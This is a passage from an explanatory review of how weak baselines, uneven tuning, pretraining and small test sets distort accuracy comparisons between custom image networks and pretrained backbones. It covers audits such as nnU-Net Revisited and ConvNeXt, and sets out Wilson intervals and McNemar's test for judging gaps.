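The better ImageNet recipe made much less difference after fine-tuning. Starting from the 80.4% weights instead of the 76.1% weights raised accuracy by 0.7 points on a dataset of plants and animals, by 0.3 points or less on cars and two sets of everyday objects, and not at all on flowers. Using the older ResNet-50 weights therefore probably lowers a paper's fine-tuned baseline only slightly on similar images.

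*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares a carefully tuned baseline with published results in domain generalisation, where a model is trained on several kinds of pictures, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested on a kind absent from training, such as sketches. Researchers had proposed many special algorithms for this task. The baseline, ordinary training on all the available pictures, beat the best published result by 0.8 to 2.0 points on all four datasets where the paper makes this comparison.

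Comparing these results for ordinary training with the older algorithms' published results would have been unfair. Ordinary training had stronger data augmentation and used ResNet-50, while most earlier researchers had used the smaller ResNet-18 on two of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore gave eight special algorithms the same networks and augmentation, and ran 20 random trials for every algorithm and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all. Across seven datasets, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and the special algorithms 65.5% to 67.2%. The special algorithms' published advantage had disappeared, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their results do not refute the earlier work and that some algorithms might still gain more from similar techniques.

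One large gap depended on which pictures were used to choose the settings. In Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset, the colour of a digit is a misleading clue to its label. With settings chosen on held-out pictures from the training domains, an algorithm called IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With settings chosen on pictures from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could do much better, but finding the right settings required labelled pictures from the new domain.

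*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a possible reason why the special algorithms gain so little. Many add a penalty to the training error to encourage generalisation, and reducing the penalty can leave the ordinary training error higher than necessary.

### A gap that survived, and a baseline that was missing

Semi-supervised learning trains a network on a small set of labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The natural baseline is the same network trained on the labelled images alone. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) ran 1,000 tuning trials each for this baseline and every semi-supervised method. They then simplified the best settings by hand, so that most were the same for every method.

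Laine and Aila's Π-Model trains a network to give the same answer when an unlabelled picture is randomly altered. They had reported that it cut the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the new experiments, it cut the error from 20.26% to 16.37%, so the gap shrank from 22.5 points to 3.9.

The stronger baseline accounts for 14.6 points of that reduction. The other 4.0 points arose because the re-implemented Π-Model did worse than the original. Oliver and colleagues used a different architecture and training procedure, and they warn against comparing their scores directly with earlier ones. But the original baseline still looks weak, because Tarvainen and Valpola had reported an error of 20.66% for what was apparently the same network.

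The best semi-supervised method in the new experiments had an error of 13.13%. The researchers then tried a baseline that papers on semi-supervised learning often left out. They pretrained the same network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Its error was 12.09%, lower than the best semi-supervised method's, even though they did no tuning specifically for it. When they removed 252 ImageNet categories that resembled those in CIFAR-10, the error rose to 12.91%.

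The same pretraining approach gave no convincing results on photographs of house numbers, which look much less like ImageNet. Semi-supervised methods cut the baseline's error there from 12.8% to as little as 5.4%.

These experiments also show that re-tuning is limited by the size of the validation set. The standard validation set for the house numbers has about 7,000 labelled pictures, seven times as many as the training set. When the validation set was one tenth the size of the training set, the researchers could no longer tell the methods apart. A laboratory with a few hundred pictures might not find the best settings even if it ran 1,000 trials. Brigato's searches were more realistic in this respect, since they used about 200 validation pictures for some datasets.

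### Medical segmentation

Segmentation means labelling every point in a picture or scan, for example as kidney, tumour or background. The usual network for medical scans is U-Net, a convolutional design from 2015. The software package nnU-Net, released in 2018, automatically configures a U-Net for each new dataset. Researchers have since published many other architectures, including transformers, that they say work better.

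In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested such claims on six datasets of three-dimensional scans. They used five-fold cross-validation and ran each training on a single graphics card of the same type. Each method used its automatic configuration if it had one, and otherwise the published settings for the most similar dataset or the defaults. They lowered the learning rate if training failed to converge, but didn't search for the best settings.

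The table gives results for the three datasets they consider best for comparing methods. The scores measure how much the predicted and true regions overlap, and 100 would be perfect.

| Method | Kidney tumours | Abdominal organs | Heart | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net (2018) | 86.0 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 9 |
| nnFormer (transformer) | 75.9 | 81.6 | 92.4 | 8 |
| SwinUNETR-V2 (transformer) | 84.1 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 15 |
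| U-Mamba | 86.2 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 24 |
| U-Mamba without its Mamba layers | 86.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 24 |
| MedNeXt (convolutional) | 88.3 | 89.6 | 92.7 | 68 |
| nnU-Net, larger version | 88.2 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 35 |

All four of the newer transformer designs trained within nnU-Net did worse than the 2018 baseline on five of the six datasets, though two beat it on the heart scans. For these methods, the published advantage mostly reversed.

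U-Mamba's advantage came from shortcut connections between layers rather than from its Mamba layers, a recent alternative to transformers. The original paper compared a U-Net that had both with a plain U-Net. When Isensee and colleagues switched the Mamba layers off, the scores changed by less than 0.3 points on every dataset.

MedNeXt did best on five of the six datasets, so it kept its lead over the 2018 baseline, but it took more than seven times as long to train as that baseline. On kidney tumours and abdominal organs, the larger nnU-Net came within 0.2 points of MedNeXt with half the training time. Part of MedNeXt's remaining advantage came from the resolution to which it resampled the scans.

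Isensee led the development of nnU-Net, and the audit did not search thoroughly for the best settings for the newer methods, so it may favour nnU-Net. The auditors argue that tuning by hand is error-prone even with equal budgets, and that a new method should come with instructions for adapting it. They point out that the inventors of most competing methods had built them inside nnU-Net. SwinUNETR, a transformer, was not built that way, and the auditors had to adapt it themselves because its instructions were incomplete.

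They also tested a rival package, Auto3DSeg, which had recently won several competitions. With its automatic settings, all three of its networks scored below the 2018 nnU-Net, and further manual changes did not make them competitive. The competition wins show that experts can get much better results from it, so these results are best read as a comparison of what a user would get from each method's standard configuration.

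*nnU-Net Revisited* used large three-dimensional datasets with several categories, as *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) notes, and its ranking may not hold for a few hundred two-dimensional images. *U-Bench* (2025) is broader and compares 100 variants of U-Net. Many scored higher than their baseline on data like their training data, but few of those gains were statistically significant. The gains were substantial when the networks were applied to other datasets without further training. A new design can therefore have a real advantage that the usual test doesn't measure.

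### A large gap from mismatched data and picture size

*Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) audits sources of unfair comparison other than tuning. It compares how well two kinds of model find defects in drone photographs of power lines. Vision-only networks take just the picture, while vision-language models combine a picture with text. When the comparison was uncontrolled, one kind led the other by 13 to 15 points on a simple two-category screening task.

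The researchers then split the data into training and test pictures the same way for both kinds of model. The difference between the best model of each kind fell to 0.03 points. On 48 pictures, only one of these two models was right, and each was right on 24 of them. The original lead had disappeared, but the researchers note that this doesn't prove the two kinds are equally good.

On a harder task with seven categories, most of the gap between the vision-only networks and the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B came from the resolution of their input images. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model of similar size, beat InternVL3.5-8B by 11.2 points on the same task with identical training and evaluation.

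## When does a gap come from architecture or pretraining after all?

Many published gaps disappeared against better baselines, but a few methods, such as Harmonic Networks and MedNeXt, kept part of their lead. Experiments that change only the layers or only the starting weights can measure how much architecture or pretraining contributes.

### Changing only the layers

By 2021, vision transformers had overtaken convolutional networks on ImageNet. Swin-T, a transformer that relates patches of a picture to their neighbours within small windows, reached 81.3% accuracy, while the usual figure for ResNet-50 was 76.1%. Transformers had also arrived with new training recipes, as *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) points out, but many researchers credited the gap to the transformer's design. Liu, Mao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 300 epochs instead of 90, with a newer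 optimizer, stronger data augmentation and more regularization, much as Swin's developers had trained Swin. The new recipe alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 78.8%, closing about half of the gap.

They then kept that recipe and changed the network's layers step by step, borrowing ideas from Swin but not its attention mechanism, which relates the patches to each other. The table shows the accuracy after each change, averaged over three random seeds from the second row on. The last column shows how many billions of operations the network needs to classify one picture.

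| Change | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.1% | 4.1 |
| Modern recipe, same layers | 78.8% | 4.1 |
| Redistribute the layers among the network's four stages | 79.4% | 4.5 |
| Cut the picture into small patches at the start | 79.5% | 4.4 |
| Let each 3 × 3 filter read only one channel | 78.3% | 2.4 |
| Widen the network | 80.5% | 5.3 |
| Make each block widest in the middle | 80.6% | 4.6 |
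| Move the one-channel filters to the start of each block | 79.9% | 4.1 |
| Enlarge those filters to 7 × 7 | 80.6% | 4.2 |
| Use a different activation function, and fewer of them | 81.3% | 4.2 |
| Use fewer normalization layers, of a different type | 81.5% | 4.5 |
| Shrink the picture in separate layers | 82.0% | 4.5 |

The final network, ConvNeXt-T, is 5.84 points more accurate than the original ResNet-50. The training recipe accounts for 2.69 of those points and the changes to the layers for 3.15. The spread between seeds was at most 0.18 points, so the effect of the layers isn't due to chance. Liu and colleagues chose which changes to keep by testing them on the same images they used to report accuracy. This inflates the result, but the inflation should be small because the spread is so small.

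The gain is hard to credit to any one layer. One-channel filters lowered accuracy by 1.2 points but nearly halved the computation, which allowed a wider network that raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Moving those filters also lowered accuracy until the researchers enlarged them. In the same experiment with the larger ResNet-200, the training recipe added 2.9 points and the design changes added 2.5.

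The recipe was similar to ones developed for transformers, so it may not have been the best for ResNet-50. Wightman and colleagues reached 80.4% with a 600-epoch recipe designed for that network. ConvNeXt-T scores only 1.6 points higher than that, though it trained for half as many epochs. The new layers therefore probably add 1.5 to 3 points on ImageNet. They combine ideas that other researchers had tested separately over about a decade.

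### Convolutions and transformers with equal pretraining

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer and reported that it needed a quarter to half as much pretraining compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Many researchers concluded that transformers benefit more from very large datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) using NFNets, a newer family of convolutional networks. They pretrained NFNets of several sizes on about 4 billion labelled images, tuned the learning rate for each training length, and fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet.

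The largest NFNet reached 90.3% after about 110,000 core-hours of pretraining. Two transformers that would have needed an estimated 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours on the same type of chip had reached 90.2% and 90.3%. A third, at 280,000 core-hours, had reached 90.45%. With similar amounts of pretraining compute, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of architecture therefore almost disappeared.

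Pretraining still made a large difference. The best published score for an NFNet trained only on ImageNet was 86.8%, while a larger, pretrained NFNet reached 90.4% with extra augmentation during fine-tuning. Some of that 3.6-point gap may come from the difference in size.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The transformer scores came from earlier papers that used a slightly smaller version of the dataset for pretraining, and NFNets were optimized for the chip used to measure the hours. Smith and colleagues also limit their conclusion to "sensibly designed" networks, which can represent the task and train stably. That conclusion may not apply to a custom network as small as the one Suny and colleagues built.

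### Changing only the starting weights

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* is the broadest test of pretraining on ordinary photographs. In it, Kornblith, Shlens and Le compared 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets, which had between 2,040 and 75,750 training pictures each. They trained each network from scratch and also fine-tuned it from ImageNet weights, choosing the learning rate and weight decay on validation pictures in both cases.

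Each run also lasted 20,000 steps of 256 pictures, or about 630 epochs on a dataset of 8,144 car photographs. Many custom-network papers stop after 20 epochs or fewer.

Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, so poor tuning alone doesn't explain the benefit of pretraining. The size of that benefit varied greatly, though. On the car photographs, the best network, Inception v4, scored 93.3% with pretraining and 92.7% without. On aircraft, it scored 89.0% with pretraining and 88.8% without. This matches the tuned results of Li and colleagues, where fine-tuning led slightly on cars and aircraft and by much more on birds, flowers and dogs.

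The benefit of pretraining seems to depend on whether it required similar distinctions, as well as on whether the pictures look alike. Pretraining on ImageNet helps less with cars and aircraft than the similarity of the pictures might suggest. ImageNet has 12,455 car photographs, more than the car dataset's training set, but it sorts them into only 10 broad categories, such as sports cars, while the car dataset has 196 makes and models. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without learning to tell one model of saloon from another. By contrast, ImageNet has 59 categories of birds and most of the cat and dog breeds in the pet dataset.

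Pretraining also saved a lot of time, even where it added little accuracy. Inception v4 took an average of 26 epochs to get close to its best accuracy when pretrained, compared with 444 when trained from scratch.

### How the benefit shrinks with more data

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the comparison on subsets of their datasets. With 47 to 800 pictures in total, frozen features did about as well as fine-tuning or better, and pretraining helped greatly on every dataset. On aircraft, training from scratch caught up at 1,600 pictures, or 16 per category. But they chose settings on a large validation set, so a laboratory with only 1,600 labelled pictures might not match that result.

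The retinal experiments by Raghu and colleagues show the change in more detail. The table gives ResNet-50's AUC scores for detecting diabetic eye disease. In the third column, the network started from random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the pretrained network's. This keeps the scale of the pretrained weights but removes everything the network had learned about images.

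| Training pictures | Random weights | Random weights, pretrained scale | Pretrained weights | Lead of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | | 94.6% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 1.5 |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 0.1 |

Most of the benefit was gone at 50,000 images. With 10,000, the right scale alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points. So even when two runs differ only in their starting weights, part of the gap can come from how easily the network trains rather than from what it learned on ImageNet. Better-chosen random starting weights might close that part of the gap without pretraining.

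Raghu and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, with about 223,000 training images. Pretraining changed ResNet-50's scores by between −1.1 and +0.6 points across five conditions, with no clear overall benefit. The result for oedema (fluid in the lungs) doesn't fit their argument about network size. ResNet-50 gained only half a point from pretraining, while two of their custom networks gained almost 5 points, including the smallest, which is about a twentieth the size of ResNet-50.

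The X-ray experiments used fixed standard settings that weren't tuned for each network, which could have hurt the performance of either the pretrained or the randomly initialized version. The small differences on X-rays are therefore less certain than the results from the tuned experiments on photographs.

Medical images also look very different from ImageNet's. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) gives this mismatch, especially for grey-scale scans, as a reason pretraining doesn't consistently help in medicine. But pretraining can still help on images unlike ImageNet's when data are scarce, as Brigato and colleagues found with skin lesions and medieval handwriting.

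More pretraining data can still help when the new task already has over a million pictures. Liu and colleagues pretrained ConvNeXt on ImageNet-22K, which has about 14 million pictures and includes the usual ImageNet categories. This raised accuracy over training on the usual ImageNet alone by 0.8 points for the smallest version, and by 1.5, 2.0 and 2.3 points for the next three sizes. Here the benefit did grow with the size of the network, as Raghu and colleagues would predict.

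### When the network trained from scratch was the weak baseline

In some fields, researchers pretrain large networks on the field's own data and call them foundation models, because others can adapt them to many tasks. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, examined three such fields: genomics, satellite imaging and time series forecasting. They found that many papers compared a new foundation model only with other foundation models or a few simple baselines, so they built stronger baselines that learned only from each task's training data.

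For genomics and satellite images, the researchers automated the design of a custom network. Their method started with a standard convolutional network, such as a Wide ResNet, and searched for the best filter size and filter spacing in each layer. It then tried 200 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum, dropout and random seed, stopping the weak ones early, and trained the network with the best combination for 200 epochs. For genomics, they did this with two starting networks and chose between them using validation data.

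For forecasting, Xu and colleagues used autoregression, a much older method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. Standard software for Auto-ARIMA, a related method, usually uses at most about five earlier values. They allowed up to 512 and fitted the model on a graphics card.

The next table gives average results over 18 genomics tasks, 9 satellite tasks and 28 forecasting tasks. For forecasting, lower is better.

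| Field | Simple baseline | Tuned baseline | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics (score from 0 to 1) | 0.694 (Wide ResNet) | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| Satellite pictures (%) | 74.0 (Wide ResNet) | 77.9 | 78.8 |
| Forecasting (error) | 0.896 (Auto-ARIMA) | 0.551 | 0.538 |

The best foundation model beat the simple baselines in all three fields. Against the tuned baselines, it lost in genomics, its lead on satellite images shrank from 4.8 points to 1, and its lead in forecasting almost disappeared. The tuned forecasting model has at most 513 weights, while the best foundation model has 5 million.

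The genomics average combines two groups of tasks with different results. On ten tasks about chemical changes to histones, the proteins that package DNA, the tuned networks averaged 0.69 and NT-Multispecies, a foundation model with 500 million weights, averaged 0.57. On the other eight tasks, which include finding promoters and splice sites, the foundation model averaged 0.86 and the tuned networks 0.85. Pretraining therefore seemed to help slightly on some tasks.

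The extra tuning may also have biased the comparison in the other direction. For genomics, Xu and colleagues took the foundation models' scores from published results and assumed the developers had tuned the models well. For satellite images, they fine-tuned the models themselves but tried only four learning rates, and their scores on older benchmarks were consistently below the published ones. But they also followed earlier papers in using no validation set for these models, which tends to make scores too high. The 1-point lead on satellite images could therefore be too small or too large.

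The researchers also repeated the comparison with 20% of the training data, where pretraining should help more. Only one or two foundation models in each field beat the tuned baselines. But a fifth of a genomics dataset still contains about 1,100 to 10,700 sequences, so the test doesn't show how the models would compare with only a few hundred. The results also don't cover other uses of foundation models, such as exploratory research in genomics.

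### The choice of pretrained backbone

Even when a paper fine-tunes its baselines properly, the result depends on which backbones it includes. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023) compares many public pretrained networks, along with randomly initialized ones, on tasks ranging from medical and satellite images to object detection. It notes that the choice of pretrained network can make a significant difference.

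Jeevan and Sethi (2024), in *Which Backbone to Use*, give an idea of how large that difference can be. They fully fine-tuned eleven ImageNet-pretrained networks, each with fewer than 30 million weights, on 18 datasets. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Lowest of eleven | Highest of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 82.0 | 89.5 | 78.1 | 89.5 |
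| Bird species | 75.3 | 81.9 | 66.9 | 81.9 |
| Car models | 90.8 | 92.3 | 85.5 | 92.3 |
| Textures | 68.2 | 73.7 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| Plant diseases | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Galaxies | 84.8 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 95.1 |
| Breast tissue, average | 98.8 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 99.4 |

A custom network that scored 80% on the birds would beat ResNet-50 by almost 5 points but trail ConvNeXt-Tiny by 2. On the plant diseases, all eleven networks were within 0.2 points of each other, so the choice of baseline would hardly matter.

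These comparisons have their own tuning problems. Jeevan and Sethi used the same learning rates for every network and reported the best of three runs on the test pictures. ConvNeXt did so badly on breast tissue that they conclude it is poorly suited to medical images. But they began training at a learning rate of 0.001, 20 times the 0.00005 that Liu and colleagues used to fine-tune ConvNeXt on ImageNet. With only about 1,400 training pictures per tissue dataset, the high rate may have damaged the pretrained weights. A run at a lower rate would help to settle this. WaveMix, which Jeevan and Sethi helped to invent, scored highest on galaxies, so that result also needs an independent test.

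Their ResNet-50 may have been at a disadvantage too. The ResNet-50 weights they downloaded score 76.1% on ImageNet, the same as with the original training recipe, while the ResNeXt-50 weights score 81.2%. Wightman and colleagues found almost no difference between the two architectures when both were trained with the same recipe, so most of the 5-point gap probably comes from how the downloaded weights were trained. But better ImageNet weights usually add less than a point after fine-tuning, so they are unlikely to explain all of ConvNeXt-Tiny's lead on birds.

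The pretraining recipe matters much more for frozen features. When Kornblith and colleagues trained all 16 networks on ImageNet in the same way, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy with frozen features was 0.99. With weights downloaded from public collections, it fell to 0.37. Some of the downloaded weights, including those for the Inception family, came from training with extra regularization that slightly improved ImageNet accuracy but made the frozen features worse. For Inception networks, the loss in frozen-feature accuracy was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 architectures. Rankings of frozen, downloaded backbones may therefore reflect the pretraining recipes as much as the architectures.

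### When VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are the only baselines

VGG-16 dates from 2014 and ResNet-50 from 2015, but both still appear as baselines in 2026 papers on custom networks. Some backbone comparisons also use mostly older networks. Abou Baker and colleagues tested eleven backbones, the newest from 2019.

If a custom network beats only these two, the paper supports the claim that it beats them as trained. It doesn't support the broader claim that designing a network works better than fine-tuning a pretrained one, because a newer backbone might have won. On the rice pictures, for example, Khan and colleagues' custom network beat a frozen ResNet-50 but lost to a frozen ConvNeXt-Tiny.

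The benefit of a newer backbone depends on the images. In Jeevan and Sethi's experiments, ConvNeXt-Tiny beat ResNet-50 by 1 to 8 points on seven datasets of ordinary photographs, but did no better on plant diseases and much worse on breast tissue. An older baseline is therefore not always weak, and researchers who add a newer backbone still have to tune it.

The lack of newer baselines is mainly a problem when the custom network wins. If it loses to a well-tuned ResNet-50, a stronger backbone would only widen the gap.

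### Which effects remain after tuning

Pretraining can leave a gap of 10 points or more after researchers tune both models, but mainly when the new dataset is small and its categories resemble those used in pretraining. The gap can fall to a point or two with several thousand pictures if the new task needs different distinctions, as with cars and aircraft. On retinal photographs, it was below half a point with 50,000 or more pictures. But pretraining on billions of pictures added several points even on ImageNet.

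Accuracy differences between well-designed architectures are usually small. The gap between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt on ImageNet was about 1.5 to 3 points, and the gap between large convolutional networks and transformers with equal pretraining was close to zero. A specialized architecture can help more on unusual images, as Harmonic Networks did on medieval handwriting. But architecture is unlikely to fully explain a custom network's 15-point lead over a fine-tuned backbone on a few thousand photographs, so a reader should first check how the backbone was trained.

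## How large must a gap be on a small test set?

When Tanvir and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 on the road damage pictures instead of freezing it, its accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Their test set seems to have held only 68 pictures, so this gain amounts to one more picture classified correctly. Many papers on custom networks use test sets of about this size, where chance alone can produce a gap of several points.

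### The range around one accuracy

Suppose a trained network would get a fraction p of all pictures of some kind right. Each test picture scores 1 if the network gets it right and 0 if not. The score averages p, and its variance, the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). If the n test pictures are independent, their variances add up to np(1 − p). Accuracy is the total score divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error:

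SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured accuracy, which is used in place of the unknown p. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the 95% describes the method, not any single range. If researchers drew many test sets and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges should contain the true accuracy.

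The table applies the formula to four test set sizes from the Dhaka papers, using the possible score closest to 94% in each case. The last column gives a better range, explained below.

| Test pictures | Correct | Accuracy | Simple 95% range | Wilson 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 42 | 93.3% | 86.0% to 100.6% | 82.1% to 97.7% |
| 68 | 64 | 94.1% | 88.5% to 99.7% | 85.8% to 97.7% |
| 90 | 85 | 94.4% | 89.7% to 99.2% | 87.6% to 97.6% |
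| 1,400 | 1,316 | 94.0% | 92.8% to 95.2% | 92.6% to 95.1% |

With 68 pictures, the simple range is about 6 points either way. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pictures, so halving it takes four times as many.

The true range is wider when test pictures resemble each other. The 1,400 test pictures in the table show rice kernels, and the dataset has four views of each kernel. A random split would put about 1,200 different kernels in the test set. Even if a network always got all of a kernel's test views right or all of them wrong, the range would grow only from 1.2 points either way to 1.4. The effect would be much larger if a test set had 50 scans from each of 20 patients.

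### Why the simple formula fails near 100%

The first row of the table has an upper limit of 100.6%, which is impossible. The formula does worse when a network gets every picture right, because the standard error is then zero and the range shrinks to exactly 100%. A network with a true accuracy of 98% would get all 68 pictures right about a quarter of the time, and each time the formula would wrongly rule out 98%.

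Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this failure with simulated test scores. Their paper is about language models, but the same arithmetic applies to images. With 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the simple 95% range contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the formula least reliable for small test sets and high accuracies, which are usual in custom-network papers.

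The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true accuracy, not from the measured one. It keeps every value of p for which the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a perfect score, that condition is

(1 − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

which simplifies to p ≥ n/(n + 3.84). A score of 68 out of 68 therefore gives a range of 94.7% to 100%, and 90 out of 90 gives 95.9% to 100%.

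The Clopper-Pearson interval is another option. It uses exact binomial probabilities and is usually a little wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval for that reason, while *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes the extra width as a modest drawback. Either interval is much better than the simple formula on a test set of 45 or 90 pictures.

### Comparing two models on the same pictures

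When two networks classify the same pictures, only the pictures that exactly one of them gets right can show a difference in accuracy. In that case, checking whether the networks' ranges overlap wastes information, because some pictures are hard for every network and affect both scores alike.

Suppose one network gets 80 of 100 test pictures right and a second gets 88. A test that treats the scores as coming from separate sets of pictures gives a p-value of 0.12, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two networks were equally good. Now suppose the second network is right on all 80 pictures that the first gets right, plus 8 more. A paired test, which compares the networks picture by picture, gives p = 0.008. But the same two scores could also come from networks that disagree on 32 pictures, with the second right on 20 of them and the first on 12. The paired test then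 gives p = 0.22.

The paired test is McNemar's, which dates from 1947. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over a comparison of two separate proportions, following work by Dietterich in 1998. The exact version has three steps:

1. Count the pictures that only the first model gets right (b) and those that only the second gets right (c). Ignore the rest.
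2. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c pictures is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin.
3. Calculate the chance that b + c coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c, in either direction.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example that compares a new method with an old one on 20 test problems. Both methods solve 7 problems and both fail on 4. The new method alone solves 8, and the old one alone solves 1. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would be as likely as getting at least 8 heads or at least 8 tails in 9 fair coin flips, so p = 2 × (9 + 1)/512 = 0.039. The new method's lead of 35 percentage points is therefore only just significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

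The exact test is somewhat too conservative. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the example above, it gives p = 0.02.

With the exact test, a lead of five pictures or fewer can't reach p < 0.05, whatever the size of the test set. If every disagreement favours the same model, five disagreements give p = 2/32, or 0.06, and six give p = 2/64, or 0.03. A lead of six pictures is 13.3 percentage points on a test set of 45, 8.8 on 68, 6.7 on 90 and 0.4 on 1,400.

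A lead of six pictures is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the weaker model is never right where the stronger one is wrong. If two models disagreed on 140 of 1,400 pictures, the stronger one would need a lead of 26 pictures, or 1.9 percentage points.

In the fish comparison described at the start, InceptionV3 got 25 of 44 photographs right and the custom network got 17, a lead of 18 points. This lead would be significant only if the custom network was right on at most two photographs that InceptionV3 got wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, there would be about seven such photographs, and p would be 0.13. The published scores don't show how much the mistakes overlapped.

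### Road damage in three papers

The road damage dataset has 450 pictures. Three of the Dhaka groups compared a custom network with pretrained ones on it, and each group scored all its networks on the same held-out pictures. Suny and colleagues report testing on 90. Avro and colleagues held out 20%, which is also 90. Tanvir and colleagues don't give a number, but their test accuracies of 91.18% and 98.53% match 62 and 67 correct out of 68. Their validation accuracies match a set of 67, and 15% of 450 is 67.5, so it is fairly safe to infer that they tested on 68.

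None of the papers lists which pictures each network got wrong, so b and c are usually unknown. But if one network gets everything right, every disagreement must favour it, so the two totals are enough to run the test. In the other rows of the table, the p-value depends on how many mistakes the two networks shared.

| Paper | Custom network | Pretrained network | Lead in points | Exact McNemar p |
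|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanvir and colleagues | 62 of 68 | ResNet-18 or VGG-16, fine-tuned, 68 of 68 | 8.8 | 0.03 |
| Tanvir and colleagues | 62 of 68 | ResNet-18 or VGG-16, frozen, 67 of 68 | 7.4 | 0.06 or 0.13 |
| Suny and colleagues | 79 of 90 | VGG-16, fine-tuned, 90 of 90 | 12.2 | 0.001 |
| Suny and colleagues | 79 of 90 | ResNet-50, fine-tuned, 87 of 90 | 8.9 | 0.008 to 0.06 |
| Avro and colleagues | 86 of 90 | VGG-16, frozen, 88 of 90 | 2.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

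The evidence for a real accuracy gap is strong only for Suny and colleagues' VGG-16. Tanvir and colleagues' result with fine-tuned networks passes the usual significance threshold, but their table contains many such comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass by chance if all the networks were equally good.

In Avro and colleagues' study, VGG-16 got two more pictures right than the custom network, which is no evidence of a difference. The custom network got 83, 84 or 86 right depending on its learning rate and dropout, so changing those settings moved its score by up to three pictures. They also scored each network on the same pictures they had used to choose its best epoch, and McNemar's test doesn't correct for that.

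A small p-value doesn't show what caused a gap. Suny and colleagues' p-value of 0.001 is good evidence that their trained VGG-16 would beat their trained custom network on more pictures like these. The custom network had only two convolutional layers and was trained for 5 epochs from random weights, while VGG-16 started from ImageNet weights. Any of these differences could explain the result, and testing on 9,000 pictures instead of 90 wouldn't make their effects easier to separate.

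### Checking whether a percentage is possible

The arithmetic that recovered Tanvir and colleagues' test set can also expose errors. A network gets a whole number of pictures right, so its accuracy multiplied by the size of the test set must be a whole number, apart from a small difference due to rounding. The simplest check is to divide the whole numbers just above and below this product by the size of the test set and see whether either result rounds to the published accuracy.

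The road damage accuracies of 94.2%, 95.0% and 96.8% in *A Comparative Study of Custom CNNs, Pre-trained Models, and Transfer Learning* fail this check. The listed count of 45 test pictures may be wrong, since the table's caption includes the note "update counts if needed", but a wrong count doesn't easily explain the figures. The smallest test set that could produce all three has 278 pictures, and the whole dataset has only 450, most of which the paper assigns to training. Averaging several runs doesn't easily explain the figures either, because no average of three, five or ten runs on 45 pictures rounds to 95.0%.

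The paper's other datasets have similar problems.

| Dataset | Test pictures listed | Reported accuracies | Possible in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 45 | 94.2, 95.0, 96.8 | None |
| Footpaths | 124 | 91.9, 92.6, 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Auto-rickshaws | 133 | 89.8, 89.1, 92.1 | None |
| Mango | 570 | 90.9, 90.2, 93.4 | 90.9 and 90.2 |
| Rice | 1,400 | 91.8, 93.1, 95.0 | All |

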